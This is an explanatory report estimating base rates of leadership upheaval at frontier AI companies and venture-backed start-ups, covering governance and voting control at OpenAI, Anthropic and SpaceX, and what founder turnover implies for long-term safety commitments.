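# How often frontier AI companies should expect leadership upheaval, and what it means for their safety commitments

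## What counts as a leadership shock, and who can remove an AI company's leader

A frontier AI company is a company, or a unit of one, that trains general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. In December 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI unit of the rocket company SpaceX. A safety commitment is a public promise about a company's future conduct that is meant to reduce harm from its models. Such companies have promised, for example, to test each new model for dangerous abilities, or to hold a model back when the safeguards are not ready. A commitment can cover models that nobody will build for years, and the people who make it may leave or lose their jobs long before then. If a company promises something for ten years, how likely are the people who promised it to be in charge at the end?

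How often to expect a leadership shock depends on which events count as one. The term covers four: a chief executive's exit, a forced exit, a governance crisis, and the loss of most of the founding team.

A chief executive's exit is any departure from the top job, whatever the cause. Jensen Huang resigned from the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after 33 years in charge, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. A forced exit is a departure that the board or the owners begin, even if they later reverse it. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A governance crisis is an open conflict over who controls the company, whether or not anyone leaves. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2018, went to court to undo the company's 2025 restructuring and lost in May 2026, when a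 jury found that he had sued too late. Altman stayed in his job throughout. The loss of most of the founding team also counts as a leadership shock. OpenAI began in 2015 with eleven founders, and by the end of 2024 only Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were still there.

Three of these four examples come from OpenAI, where the number of shocks depends on which kind is counted. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Technopolis News' *Altman* (2026) still gave him that title on 18 November 2026, so the company has had no lasting change of chief executive in seven years. It has had one forced exit and at least two governance crises, since the 2023 dismissal was also a fight over control, and most of the founding team has left. Adding these counts together would be a mistake, because the events of November 2023 were at once an exit, a forced exit and a governance crisis.

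In August 2026, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Altman had kept his title at OpenAI while Brockman, the company's president, ran daily operations, and that several other senior executives had left. None of those departures counts as a leadership shock under the four definitions, though a safety commitment may well have depended on one of the people who left.

The word "founder" also needs a definition. Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing gave special voting rights to seven co-founders but not to Ben Mann. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. A majority of founders will have left after four departures if Mann is not counted, and after five if he is.

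### From a count to a rate

A base rate is how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases. The group is called the reference class, and choosing it takes most of the effort. Anthropic belongs to several: young companies that grew on investors' money, technology companies whose founders hold special votes, and the handful of frontier AI developers. Leaders may lose their jobs at quite different rates in each class, and the last, which looks like the closest match, is so small that one unusual year can change its rate a great deal.

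Companies also differ in how long they have been observable, so a bare count of exits means little. Researchers usually divide the count by company-years, where one company-year is one company observed for one year. Suppose a researcher watches 10 companies for 5 years and sees 4 chief executives leave. The exposure is 10 × 5 = 50 company-years, so the rate is 4 / 50 = 0.08 exits per company-year. This is a hazard rate, the expected number of events per company-year among the companies still at risk.

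Assuming the hazard rate stays the same from year to year, the chance that no exit happens in T years is e^(−hT), where h is the annual rate and e is about 2.718. With h = 0.08 and T = 10, the chance is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. Halving the rate to 0.04 raises it to 67%, and doubling the rate to 0.16 lowers it to 20%. If the leaders of five companies, each with a rate of 0.08, sign a pledge together, the chance that all five are still in office after ten years is about 2%, assuming that upheaval at one company doesn't affect the others.

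Which companies count as "still at risk" depends on whose departure matters. The sum above counts any leader's departure, so a company stays in the count after an exit because the successor can leave too. If only the person who made the promise matters, a company should drop out of the count at its first exit, since that person can leave only once (returns like Altman's aside). Suppose the four exits came at four different companies, halfway through the five years on average. Six companies then contribute 5 years each and four contribute 2.5, which makes 40 company-years. That gives a rate of 0.10 exits per company-year and a 37% chance of no exit in ten years, instead of 45%.

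### Who can dismiss a leader

At an ordinary company, the board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, and somebody else chooses the board. A board can act alone and quickly, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but directors who displease the people who elected them may soon lose their seats.

Blank's *Why Uber is The Revenge of the Founders*, an essay by a veteran Silicon Valley entrepreneur, describes how investors replaced the founders of young technology companies from roughly 1978 to 2008, a practice he calls "almost standard operating procedure". The typical board before a stock-market listing had two founders, two venture capitalists and one independent member, whose usual job was to tell the founder that the investors were hiring a replacement. Investors could insist on this because good companies outnumbered the funds willing to back them, and because their preferred shares came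 with contractual rights over hiring and firing the founder. They gave those rights away once they had to compete for the best companies. Blank writes from experience and does not count how many founders lost their jobs, so the essay is better evidence for why investors could replace founders than for how often they did.

In exchange, founders usually got a class of shares with extra votes (10 to 20 per share, in Blank's account) or board seats whose votes counted several times over. Either can produce founder control, which means that founders hold enough votes or board seats that outside shareholders cannot remove them. Unequal share classes are now common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States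 in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all new listings, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

The directors of a typical public company can dismiss the chief executive even if a founder holds shares with extra votes, as Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk*. Meta's directors, for example, could vote Mark Zuckerberg out, but he holds a majority of the shareholder votes and could then replace the directors.

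SpaceX's leader is even harder to remove. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and turned it into a unit called SpaceXAI, which Musk said in October would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX. Under the charter terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its stock-market listing, only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove him from the board or as chief executive or chairman. Musk owns most of those shares, and their holders also elect 51% of the directors. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, writing for public pension systems in New York and California, objected that this was stricter than the arrangements at Meta or Alphabet and made Musk in effect "unfireable". They expected him to keep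 about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), published on the eve of the planned listing in June, put his voting share above 82%.

Such a charter rules out forced removal but not other leadership shocks. SpaceX lists Musk's death, disability, or unwillingness to continue among its risk factors. It also warns that if Musk sold enough Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to choose most of the board. A forecast for SpaceX should therefore put the rate of forced exits near zero, but not the overall rate of exits.

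The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, says it controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that the nonprofit's board has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but only a non-exclusive right to remove them. The foundation's board oversees the company's board, which oversees the chief executive, so on paper a charity has final authority. But as of April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so if the foundation's board had wanted to remove the company's directors, it would mostly have been removing its own members.

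Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026), has a trust whose trustees have no financial stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including elections for the remaining seats. The right to choose most directors can still leave the trust without a majority of votes on the board. Before the listing, the board had seven seats, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders filled two, preferred investors one and the trust four. But one of the trust's seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted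 the other three.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose management can replace the head of a unit much as it would any other senior manager, without a shareholder vote. The same is true of the heads of the AI laboratories inside Meta and SpaceX. This makes "the leader" ambiguous at three of the five companies, because the head of the laboratory may be easy to replace while the head of the parent company is nearly impossible to remove. Researchers should decide which of the two to track based on who made the safety commitment and who has the authority to drop it.

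### Forced or voluntary

Knowing who can dismiss a leader does not show whether a departing leader was dismissed, and companies can disclose very little about a departure. 中国企业家杂志 reported that Huang gave up the posts of president, chief executive and director of Nvidia with immediate effect, that the finance chief took over temporarily, and that the board began looking for a permanent successor. Nvidia gave no reason in its notice. The change was probably not planned long in advance, since no successor was ready, but the notice is consistent with a dismissal, a family emergency or a sudden decision to quit.

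Boards and leaders often both prefer to keep a dismissal quiet. Announcing it risks a lawsuit and alarms customers and staff, while resigning lets the leader keep their reputation and often a severance payment. So the two sides negotiate, and the public record shows a resignation. Sometimes the record shows no departure at all. In Blank's account, the lucky founders stayed on as chairman or chief technology officer after investors replaced them, and a company can present such a move in a press release as the founder's own choice to return to technical work.

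Each rule for classifying leaders' exits errs in a known direction. Counting an exit as forced only when the company admits it will miss most negotiated resignations. Inferring force from outward signs, such as a leader leaving well before retirement age without notice or another job, catches more of them but also wrongly includes people who fell ill or were tired of the job. Press reports help with famous companies but hardly at all with obscure ones, which can make famous companies look more turbulent than they are. A dataset that records only who held the job on 31 December each year would miss Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023, because he was CEO at the end of both 2022 and 2023.

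Whether a leader was forced out or left voluntarily matters less for the ten-year promise, since the person who made it is gone either way. It matters more for judging how often boards and owners use their power to dismiss, where the uncertainty can be larger than the rate being measured. Suppose that, of the ten companies' 4 exits in 50 company-years, one was an announced dismissal, one was a retirement planned a year ahead, and two were unexplained. The rate of forced exits is then 0.02 per company-year if both unexplained departures were voluntary, and 0.06 if both were forced.

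## How often founders of venture-backed companies are replaced

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, usually over several rounds of financing, and profit when the companies go public or are sold. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew with large sums from outside investors, so venture-backed companies are an obvious first reference class. Researchers have tracked who runs such companies for more than twenty years, but their published rates of founder replacement differ by a factor of three or more.

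### What the main studies found

The best-known figures come from Noam Wasserman, who gathered them at Harvard Business School. In a Stanford talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) said that half of founders are no longer chief executive by the time their company is a little over four years old, and that the board initiated 73% of those changes. Among companies that had raised a third round of financing, 52% of founders were no longer chief executive. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011), an article on 212 American start-ups of the late 1990s and early 2000s, reports faster turnover. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the third year, 40% still held the job in the fourth, and fewer than 25% led their company when it went public.

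Two other studies looked only at companies that later listed on a stock exchange. *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2009) followed 50 of them from an early business plan to the listing and then to an annual report about three years later, roughly six years in all. The chief executive from the business plan was still in charge at 72% of the companies at the listing and at 44% by the annual report. The share with a founder as chief executive fell from 66% at the business plan to 58% at the listing and 38% by the annual report. The annual report figures cover only 32 companies, because some of the others had failed, been acquired or not yet filed a late enough report. Salim Chahine and Yan Zhang studied 1,156 venture-backed companies that listed in the United States between 1995 and 2013. According to Rice Business, where Zhang teaches, 472 of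 them (40.8%) changed chief executive between the first venture round and the listing.

Michael Ewens and Matt Marx built the largest dataset, and it points to far less turnover. Their 2013 draft, *Executive Turnover in Venture-backed Entrepreneurial Firms*, which they marked as preliminary, covers 13,298 companies founded between 1992 and 2008 that had raised money at least twice. About 5% of chief executives lost or left the job each year (the draft also gives 4%), and 14% of companies had at least one change. More than 30% had a change somewhere among their chief executives, other top officers and vice presidents, so the 14% presumably refers to chief executives alone. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017), their later study of 11,929 companies founded between 1995 and 2008, reports that about 15% had replaced at least one founder, counting founders in any senior post.

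Some founders who lose their post stay at the company. A 2002 study of about 170 young Silicon Valley companies by Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri found that venture-backed companies were more likely than others to bring in an outsider as chief executive, and did so sooner. About 40% of the founders who were replaced stayed on in another role. Ewens and Marx traced the careers of 1,322 replaced founders and found that 38% stayed, according to the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*. To count as staying, a founder had to remain for only one more year. Still, a founder who becomes chief technology officer may keep defending an old promise, though with less authority.

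### Putting the figures on one scale

Some of these results are shares of leaders who had left after several years, and others are yearly rates. The formula for the chance of no exit converts between them. If a share S of leaders is still in office after T years, then S = e^(−hT), so the yearly rate is h = −ln(S) / T.

For Wasserman's talk, S is 0.5 and T is about 4, so h = ln 2 / 4 = 0.17 exits per company-year. If boards start 73% of departures at every age, the rate of forced exits is 0.13 per company-year. His article implies a higher rate of 0.23 exits per company-year, whether calculated from half of founders being gone in three years (ln 2 / 3) or from 40% remaining in the fourth year (0.916 / 4).

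Kaplan and colleagues describe their result as turnover of roughly 10% a year, which is about what you get by dividing the 56% who left by six years. That method understates the rate because each year's departures come out of a smaller group. Accounting for the shrinking group gives a rate of −ln(1 − 0.56) / 6 = 0.821 / 6 ≈ 0.14 a year.

Ewens and Marx's 5% is already a yearly figure. If 95% of chief executives keep their jobs each year, 77% (0.95^5) are still in place after five years. Converting their later figure of 15% to a yearly rate requires a length of time. The appendix gives the companies' average age as just under four years, which makes the rate about 0.04. Converting Chahine and Zhang's result also requires a length of time, and the table assumes four years from first venture funding to listing. With six years, the rate would be 0.09.

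| Source | Who or what left | Reported result | Exits per year | No exit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserman, article | Founder as chief executive | 50% by year three | 0.23 | 31% |
| Wasserman, talk | Founder as chief executive | 50% by about year four | 0.17 | 42% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Chief executive, companies that listed | 56% in about six years | 0.14 | 50% |
| Chahine and Zhang, in Rice Business | Chief executive, companies that listed | 40.8% before listing | 0.13 | 52% |
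| Ewens and Marx, draft | Any chief executive | 5% a year | 0.05 | 77% |
| Ewens and Marx, later work | Any founder in a senior post | 15% of companies | 0.04 | 82% |

The gap widens over a long safety commitment, such as one lasting ten years. If 5% of leaders were replaced each year, 60% would still be in office at the end, compared with 18% at the rate from Wasserman's talk.

### Co-founders who leave

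More recent figures come from Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for start-ups. They include only founders who left the company altogether, not those who gave up the top job and stayed. *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* covers 18,920 American start-ups that began with two founders between 2016 and 2025. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a founder by the fourth year, which converts to 0.07 departures per company-year. Break-ups peaked in 2020–2022. *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common*, which stops at companies founded in 2024 and includes larger teams, gives a figure of 20.3% for companies founded in 2017, or 0.06 departures per company-year.

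The larger teams lost someone less often, which is odd because they had more people to lose. Carta reports in another post that 24.1% of the *founders* in two-founder teams from 2017 had left by year four. That means between 24% and 48% of the companies must have lost at least one founder. The 25.6% reported for companies is almost at the bottom of that range, and would mean that founders nearly always left in pairs. Carta may have drawn the samples differently or used "founders" and "companies" loosely, so the true rate per company could be well above 0.07.

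Losing one founder of a pair is also different from losing most of a founding team. If each founder independently left at a rate of about 0.07 a year, a large team would lose half its members in about ten years (ln 2 / 0.07). It would probably take longer, because departures are most common in the first three years. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) found this pattern among 22,352 founders in teams of two or three.

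### Why the rates differ threefold

Wasserman tracked founders who were chief executives, while Ewens and Marx's 5% covers both founders and hired managers in that job. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Ewens and Marx found that founders had the lowest risk of being replaced of any group of senior executives. They thought earlier researchers had overstated the risk to founders by relying on small, incomplete samples.

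Ewens and Marx's own records had large gaps, though. The commercial database they started from lacked the date an executive joined or left in about 70% of cases. They filled in thousands of dates from online résumés and company websites, but counted a change only if they could date it. At 1,814 companies, they knew that two people had held the same title but not when either had joined. Adding all of those to the 3,905 companies with a dated change would raise the total by up to 46%. The missing dates probably affected the data on chief executives less than the data on other officers, because Ewens and Marx assumed that a chief executive with no start date had been there since the founding. The database had also missed many founders. For the later paper, they identified 5,250 more, which raised the average founding team from 1.6 people to 2.15, according to the appendix.

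Ewens and Marx appear to have missed a good many executive changes, judging by a rough check against companies that listed. These companies must name their chief executive in the listing prospectus, so a change is hard to overlook. Chahine and Zhang found that about 40% of companies changed chief executive before listing, which is at least 0.4 changes per company. In Ewens and Marx's draft, 7.7% of executives at companies that listed ever lost their posts. With about four executives per company, the average across their whole sample, that is only about 0.3 departures per company across all senior jobs. Companies on their way to a listing may have had larger management teams, which would narrow the difference.

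Company failures also lower figures such as "14% of companies ever had a change". More than half of the companies in the draft failed within four years, many of them probably without ever changing their leader. Suppose founders lose the job at a rate of 0.17 a year and companies fail at the same rate, so that half would fail within four years. By then only 37.5% of all the companies would have replaced a founder, compared with 50% if none had failed. Failures have less effect on a yearly rate that counts only companies still operating. Researchers who rely on surveys or listings mostly see survivors, so they get a higher share than researchers who include the failures.

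The period explains little of the disagreement, since Wasserman's start-ups date from the middle of the years that Ewens and Marx covered. The period matters more when applying either rate today. *The Evolution of CEO Compensation in Venture Capital Backed Startups* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) used pay surveys of technology start-ups from 2015 and 2017. Founders made up 96% of chief executives at companies without revenue and 83% at those with revenue of up to $10 million. If companies in the second group were four years old on average, founders had given up the job at a rate of about 0.05 per founder per year, which is close to Ewens and Marx's rate. Founders had gained bargaining power by then, and often shares with extra votes. However, *CEO Turnover at Dual Class Firms* (2026) found no significant difference in tenure after a listing between companies with and without such shares,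 once cases where the company was sold were excluded.

Replacement rates can also change as a company ages. In Kaplan and colleagues' sample, 84% of the chief executives in place at the time of the business plan were still there when the company listed, a replacement rate of 0.06 a year. Of the chief executives in office at the listing, 59% were still there three years later, a rate of 0.18. A single average would hide this threefold difference within the same group of companies. The sample is small, though, and many of the later years fell in the technology crash after 2000, so this can't establish a general pattern.

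Wasserman's figures are probably too high for the average venture-backed company, and Ewens and Marx's are probably too low. But frontier AI companies are among the rare successes, so the companies that went public are a closer match for them than the average start-up is. A reasonable starting estimate for a forecast is 0.05 to 0.17 founder exits a year, with the middle of that range more likely than either end.

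### Why boards replace founders

The usual explanation for replacing founders is that the job changes faster than they can adapt. Running a laboratory of ten people takes different skills from managing a sales force and a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. Ewens and colleagues found that a start-up's chief executive begins to earn a conventional salary once the company has a tangible product. They argue that the founder is also easier to replace from then on, because the business depends less on what one person knows.

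Trouble at the company is an even stronger reason to replace a founder. Ewens and Marx labelled a company "living dead" if it had gone longer without new financing than 90% of comparable companies. Executives were 60% more likely to lose or leave their posts once their company reached that point, and bad performance had a larger effect where venture investors held more board seats. Founders can also be forced out over a scandal. Investors pressed Travis Kalanick to step down as head of Uber in 2017 after reports of sexual harassment at the company, even though it had grown enormously under him.

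A board also needs enough power to replace a founder, and founders give up some of their own with each funding round. The median founding team owns about 56% of its company after the first sizeable round and 36% after the next, the Series A, according to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026). By the Series C, two rounds later, Carta's *Dynamic duos* puts the figure at 16.1%, slightly less than the employees' share. Founders of software and AI companies usually keep more. Investors differ in how readily they use their power. In interviews summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), financiers linked replacing CEOs to long experience, a strong reputation and close industry ties among investors.

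It is hard to tell from a simple comparison whether replacing a founder helps the company. Companies that replaced a founder did worse than others, but boards may have stepped in because those companies were already failing. For the journal version of their paper, Ewens and Marx (2018) looked for replacements unrelated to a company's prospects. They used legal changes between 1995 and 2016 in how strictly fourteen American states enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Strict enforcement makes it harder to hire an experienced manager away from another company, and founders in states that tightened the rules were less likely to be replaced.

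Comparing companies across these legal changes reversed the result. In one set of estimates in the appendix, companies that replaced a founder were 6 percentage points less likely than others to reach a listing or an attractive acquisition. After the correction, they were 42 points more likely, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way. The gains were larger when the founder left altogether. The method assumes that non-compete law affects a start-up's success only through the replacement of founders. This may not hold, because the same rules also affect how easily a start-up can hire and keep engineers. Ewens and Marx found no clear effect of the rules on the number of listings and acquisitions in a state, which partly answers the objection. Their estimate also applies only where the supply of outside managers determined whether a founder was replaced, so it is a poor guide to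 cases where the board dismissed a founder over a quarrel.

A founder's death has the opposite effect. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide) studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits, with sales at the larger start-ups falling by about 60% on average. The two results are compatible because death removes founders however well they were doing, while a board can wait until it thinks it has somebody better. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen and Thompson, 2015) found that, among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster.

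*The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2015) found that among 6,130 American start-ups, those whose founders had kept control were worth less. This doesn't prove that founder control lowers a company's value, because founders of weak companies may have had fewer investors asking them to give it up. But investors who expect a company to become more valuable once its founder gives up control have a reason to replace the founder even when nobody has done anything wrong.

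### Does success put AI founders at risk?

Wasserman also found that success could lead to a founder's replacement. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) studied 202 Internet companies using event-history analysis, which estimates how the rate of an event changes after a milestone. The chance of replacement rose sharply when a company finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside financing. Once the product is finished, the CEO has to sell and manage, which the founder may never have done, and new investors can insist on a different CEO. In his later talk, Wasserman added that successful founders are the least prepared to be replaced, since they have just done what the board asked.

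Ewens and Marx confirmed part of this in their larger sample. Good news, such as a company's first revenue or a growing workforce, was associated with higher executive turnover, but bad news was associated with a much larger increase. Chen and Thompson also predicted that replacement would be most common among the best and worst performers, and their Danish data were consistent with this.

The product milestone applies poorly to frontier AI companies. They never really finish developing the product, because each new generation of models is a research project, and the technical knowledge that a software start-up can do without after launch stays valuable. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found, across several industries, that founders were more likely to remain chief executive when the top management team had more specialised technical knowledge. Most AI laboratories have such teams, although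 the knowledge may belong to colleagues who could run the company without the chief executive.

Large financing rounds may protect AI founders. In Ewens and Marx's draft, executives who joined after their company had raised more capital had lower turnover, possibly because a high valuation lets a company raise a lot of money while giving up few shares. Wasserman counted rounds, but rounds differ in how much control founders give up. A company that sells 2% of itself for billions of dollars gives up much less than one that sells a fifth for a few million. At SpaceX, Musk's ten-vote shares also make it hard for new investors to dilute his control. Applying the draft's finding to frontier AI companies is a large extrapolation, since the companies with dated records in the draft had raised about $50 million on average.

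Booming markets are more likely to have the same effect on AI companies as on others. Ewens and Marx found that executive turnover rose by 13% with each standard deviation in the number of recent listings and acquisitions in a company's industry. It also rose with the flow of new investment. Boards may be preparing for a sale or a listing at such times, but executives also get better offers elsewhere, so some of the extra departures are probably voluntary. If the same percentages hold for chief executives, a booming market would raise a rate of 5% a year to about 5.7%, and a long drought in financing would raise it to 8%. Both are less than half of Wasserman's rate, so the choice of study affects a forecast for an AI company more than either adjustment does.

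## How voting control and a stock-market listing change the rate

Frontier AI companies are now larger than most of the start-ups used to estimate these rates. Meta and Alphabet are among the largest listed companies in the world, Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, and founders hold extra votes at all three. A listing makes it easier to put pressure on a chief executive, because it gives the company many new owners and a share price that changes every day, but the founders' extra votes make it harder to remove a chief executive who refuses to leave.

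### How founders keep control

Companies with unequal voting rights usually sell the public Class A shares, with one vote each, while founders and early investors keep Class B shares with ten. Suppose the founders own a fraction f of the company, all of it in shares with v votes, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founders then hold vf / (vf + 1 − f) of the votes, which is a majority once f exceeds 1 / (v + 1). They need a little over 9% of the company with ten votes per share, and less than 5% with twenty. With ten votes per share, the 16.1% that the median founding team still owns at its Series C would carry 66% of the votes.

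Founders rarely start with that much, because early investors hold Class B shares too. But investors tend to sell sooner, and Class B shares normally become ordinary shares when sold, which raises the founders' share of the votes. *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) describes how this happened at Pinterest, an image-sharing site that listed in 2019 with 20 votes per Class B share. At the listing, the co-founders Ben Silbermann and Evan Sharp together had 13.4% of the votes. As other holders sold, Silbermann's share grew to 37%, and that of Paul Sciarra, a third co-founder who had left years before, grew to 33%. Silbermann and Sciarra together then had a majority of the votes without having needed to buy more shares.

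Palantir, a data-analysis company, went further by guaranteeing its co-founders at least 49.99% of the votes through a special class of shares held in a trust. In private companies, founders more often rely on board seats. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four seats at Zenefits, which sold personnel software. In 2016, Uber's investors let Travis Kalanick add three seats to the board and choose who filled them. A founder who controls most of the seats is unlikely to lose a board vote, but start-up boards seldom hold contested votes. According to Aran and Pollman, investors have more influence through their power to refuse the next round of funding.

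Founder control used to be unusual. When Google listed in 2004, its unequal voting rights were a novelty for a technology company, and Aran and Pollman put such structures at 3% of that year's listings. By 2017–2019, companies with both unequal voting rights and founders in control made up 19% of all listings. That figure leaves out companies with unequal voting rights but no founder in control, so unequal voting rights in general had probably spread even faster. Start-ups had become cheaper to launch, and sovereign wealth funds and other new investors were competing to back them. A 2012 American law also made it easier to stay private for longer, so founders could wait for good terms.

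Before that shift, founders rarely ran a public company for long. Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried followed about 18,000 start-ups in *Do Founders Control Start-up Firms That Go Public?* (2020). At the companies that went public, 60% of founders were no longer chief executive by the time of the listing. The rest had little voting power, and only half of them lasted another three years in the job, a rate of 0.23 exits per company-year. They estimated that a founder at the first venture round had a 0.4% chance of eventually having real control of a public company for three years.

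The 2026 study of companies with two share classes found no significant difference in founders' tenure once it excluded companies that were sold. If those founders left because they lacked votes, founders with ten votes per share should last much longer. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, or founders with plenty of votes may still give up the job.

### Why founders with the votes still leave

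Aran and Pollman argue for the second explanation. They use "ousted" broadly, for founders who had secured control but chose to resign under pressure. They attribute this pressure to falling share prices, lenders, regulators, courts, angry staff, bad press, and the founder's own exhaustion or loss of interest. No one has to outvote a founder if the pressure makes staying worse than leaving.

Uber is the best-known case. By June 2017, the company was in trouble over its treatment of women and over Greyball, a program it had used to evade law enforcement. Staff were protesting, and Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, had taken leave after his mother's death. The investors who demanded his resignation held only about 40% of the votes. Kalanick held most of the rest and could have appointed more directors, but he resigned.

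Kalanick kept his board seat, and removing the rest of his power took much longer. Benchmark, one of Uber's main investors, sued to remove him that summer, alleging that he had concealed misconduct when he won the right to fill the three extra seats. The two sides settled as part of an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Kalanick sold almost a third of his 10% stake, the board grew from 11 directors to 17, and early shareholders lost some of their voting power. He left the board in December 2019, seven months after the listing, having sold his remaining shares.

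A founder with enough votes to stay can still be forced out, as Kalanick was at Uber. He faced nearly all of these pressures in the same few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A founder facing only one of them might well have kept the job.

At WeWork, which rented out shared offices, the main pressure was financial. Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes when the company prepared to list in 2019. Investors balked at the valuation, the business model and Neumann's own conduct, and WeWork called off the listing. It then needed another source of cash, but the terms of its existing debt limited its options. Neumann also faced personal financial risk, because JPMorgan, UBS and Credit Suisse had given him hundreds of millions of dollars in credit, mainly against his WeWork shares, and could demand more collateral if the shares lost value.

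SoftBank, already the largest investor, rescued both. Neumann's votes got him very good terms. SoftBank bought most of his shares, agreed to pay him consulting fees and lent him $500 million to repay the banks. The deal later ended up in court and the parties settled. Aran and Pollman think his need to repay the loans probably helped persuade him to accept. But his votes had not kept him in the job. He had stepped down as chief executive in September 2019, about a month before SoftBank announced the rescue, so the payout better explains why he gave up his votes than why he gave up the job.

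The same thing can happen after a listing. John Foley and two other founders of the exercise-bike maker Peloton together held about 58% of the votes. When the share price collapsed, the hedge fund Blackwells Capital campaigned for Foley's removal. It could not outvote the founders, so it tried to persuade Foley himself, and in its presentation to shareholders it quoted his remarks about being a poor manager. Meanwhile, Goldman Sachs was asking him for more collateral on personal loans. He had pledged about a fifth of his stake, worth over $300 million a year earlier, and the shares had lost nine-tenths of their value. Foley stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 and as chairman that September. He denied that the loans were the main reason.

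At the meal-kit company Blue Apron, Class B holders had 98% of the votes, but the founder, Matthew Salzberg, stepped down as chief executive five months after the 2017 listing, when the shares were 70% below the offer price. Silbermann stepped down as chief executive of Pinterest in June 2022, after a 76% fall in the share price and a staff walkout over discrimination. Both men became executive chairman and kept their votes.

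We can't calculate a rate from these cases. Aran and Pollman chose most of them because the founder left, and they say the frequency is hard to quantify. To measure the effect of voting control, a researcher would need to count all the founders with control who came under similar pressure, including those who stayed. *Ousted* also includes exits that weren't forced. A forced exit has to begin with the board or the owners. Kalanick's departure clearly qualifies, but Silbermann's is doubtful, and nobody seems to have pushed Larry Page and Sergey Brin out of Alphabet in 2019.

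The main counterexample is Mark Zuckerberg, who stayed in charge of Meta, a frontier AI company, through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than 50% in its share price. Aran and Pollman attribute this largely to Meta's cash, since investors and lenders have little leverage over a company that doesn't need new money. Salzberg, by contrast, gave up the chairmanship when Blue Apron was preparing to raise $78 million. Temperament may matter as much as cash, and one exception is weak evidence. At the other extreme, Elizabeth Holmes, who had 100 votes per share at the blood-testing company Theranos, was eventually forced out, but too late to save the company.

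If cash is the deciding factor, voting control protects founders better at some AI companies than at others. Meta and Alphabet can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits. A laboratory that has to raise billions from outside investors every year or two gives those investors regular chances to set conditions, however its charter allocates votes. A high valuation protects the laboratory's founders only while it lasts. WeWork's founder lost that protection in the summer of 2019.

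A slump in AI investment would weaken several founders at once. The 2% chance that five leaders who sign a pledge together all last ten years was calculated as if their risks of leaving were independent. If these risks rise and fall together, that chance is higher, but so is the chance that several leaders leave in the same year.

### How often large listed companies change their leader

Most chief executives of large listed companies are hired managers. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton, 2012) reports that 15.8% of chief executives at large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2007 for any reason, including retirement, takeover and bankruptcy. That converts to a rate of 0.17 exits per company-year, or an 18% chance of no exit in ten years.

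This happens to equal the rate from Wasserman's talk on start-up founders, but many managers of large companies retire at a conventional age after years of planning. Founders are often decades younger when their companies list and have no customary retirement date, so 0.17 probably overstates how often they leave voluntarily. The figures are also old, and turnover was rising when they were collected, reaching 16.8% per year after 2000.

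Boards openly dismiss very few chief executives. Lucian Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), worked with a rate of about 2% a year, which would leave an 82% chance of no dismissal in ten years. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because negotiated resignations are easy to miss. If it were twice as high, the chance would be 67%. In Taylor's model, the average board dismisses so few people because it acts as though replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that figure to the executive's hold over the board and only a small part to a real cost to the company.

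Aran and Pollman cite research showing that boards also dismiss more chief executives when the whole industry does badly, even though no single executive can control that. This is further reason to expect departures at AI companies to come in clusters. Executives with more power, including founders and large shareholders, are better protected from dismissal whether the trouble is their own or the industry's.

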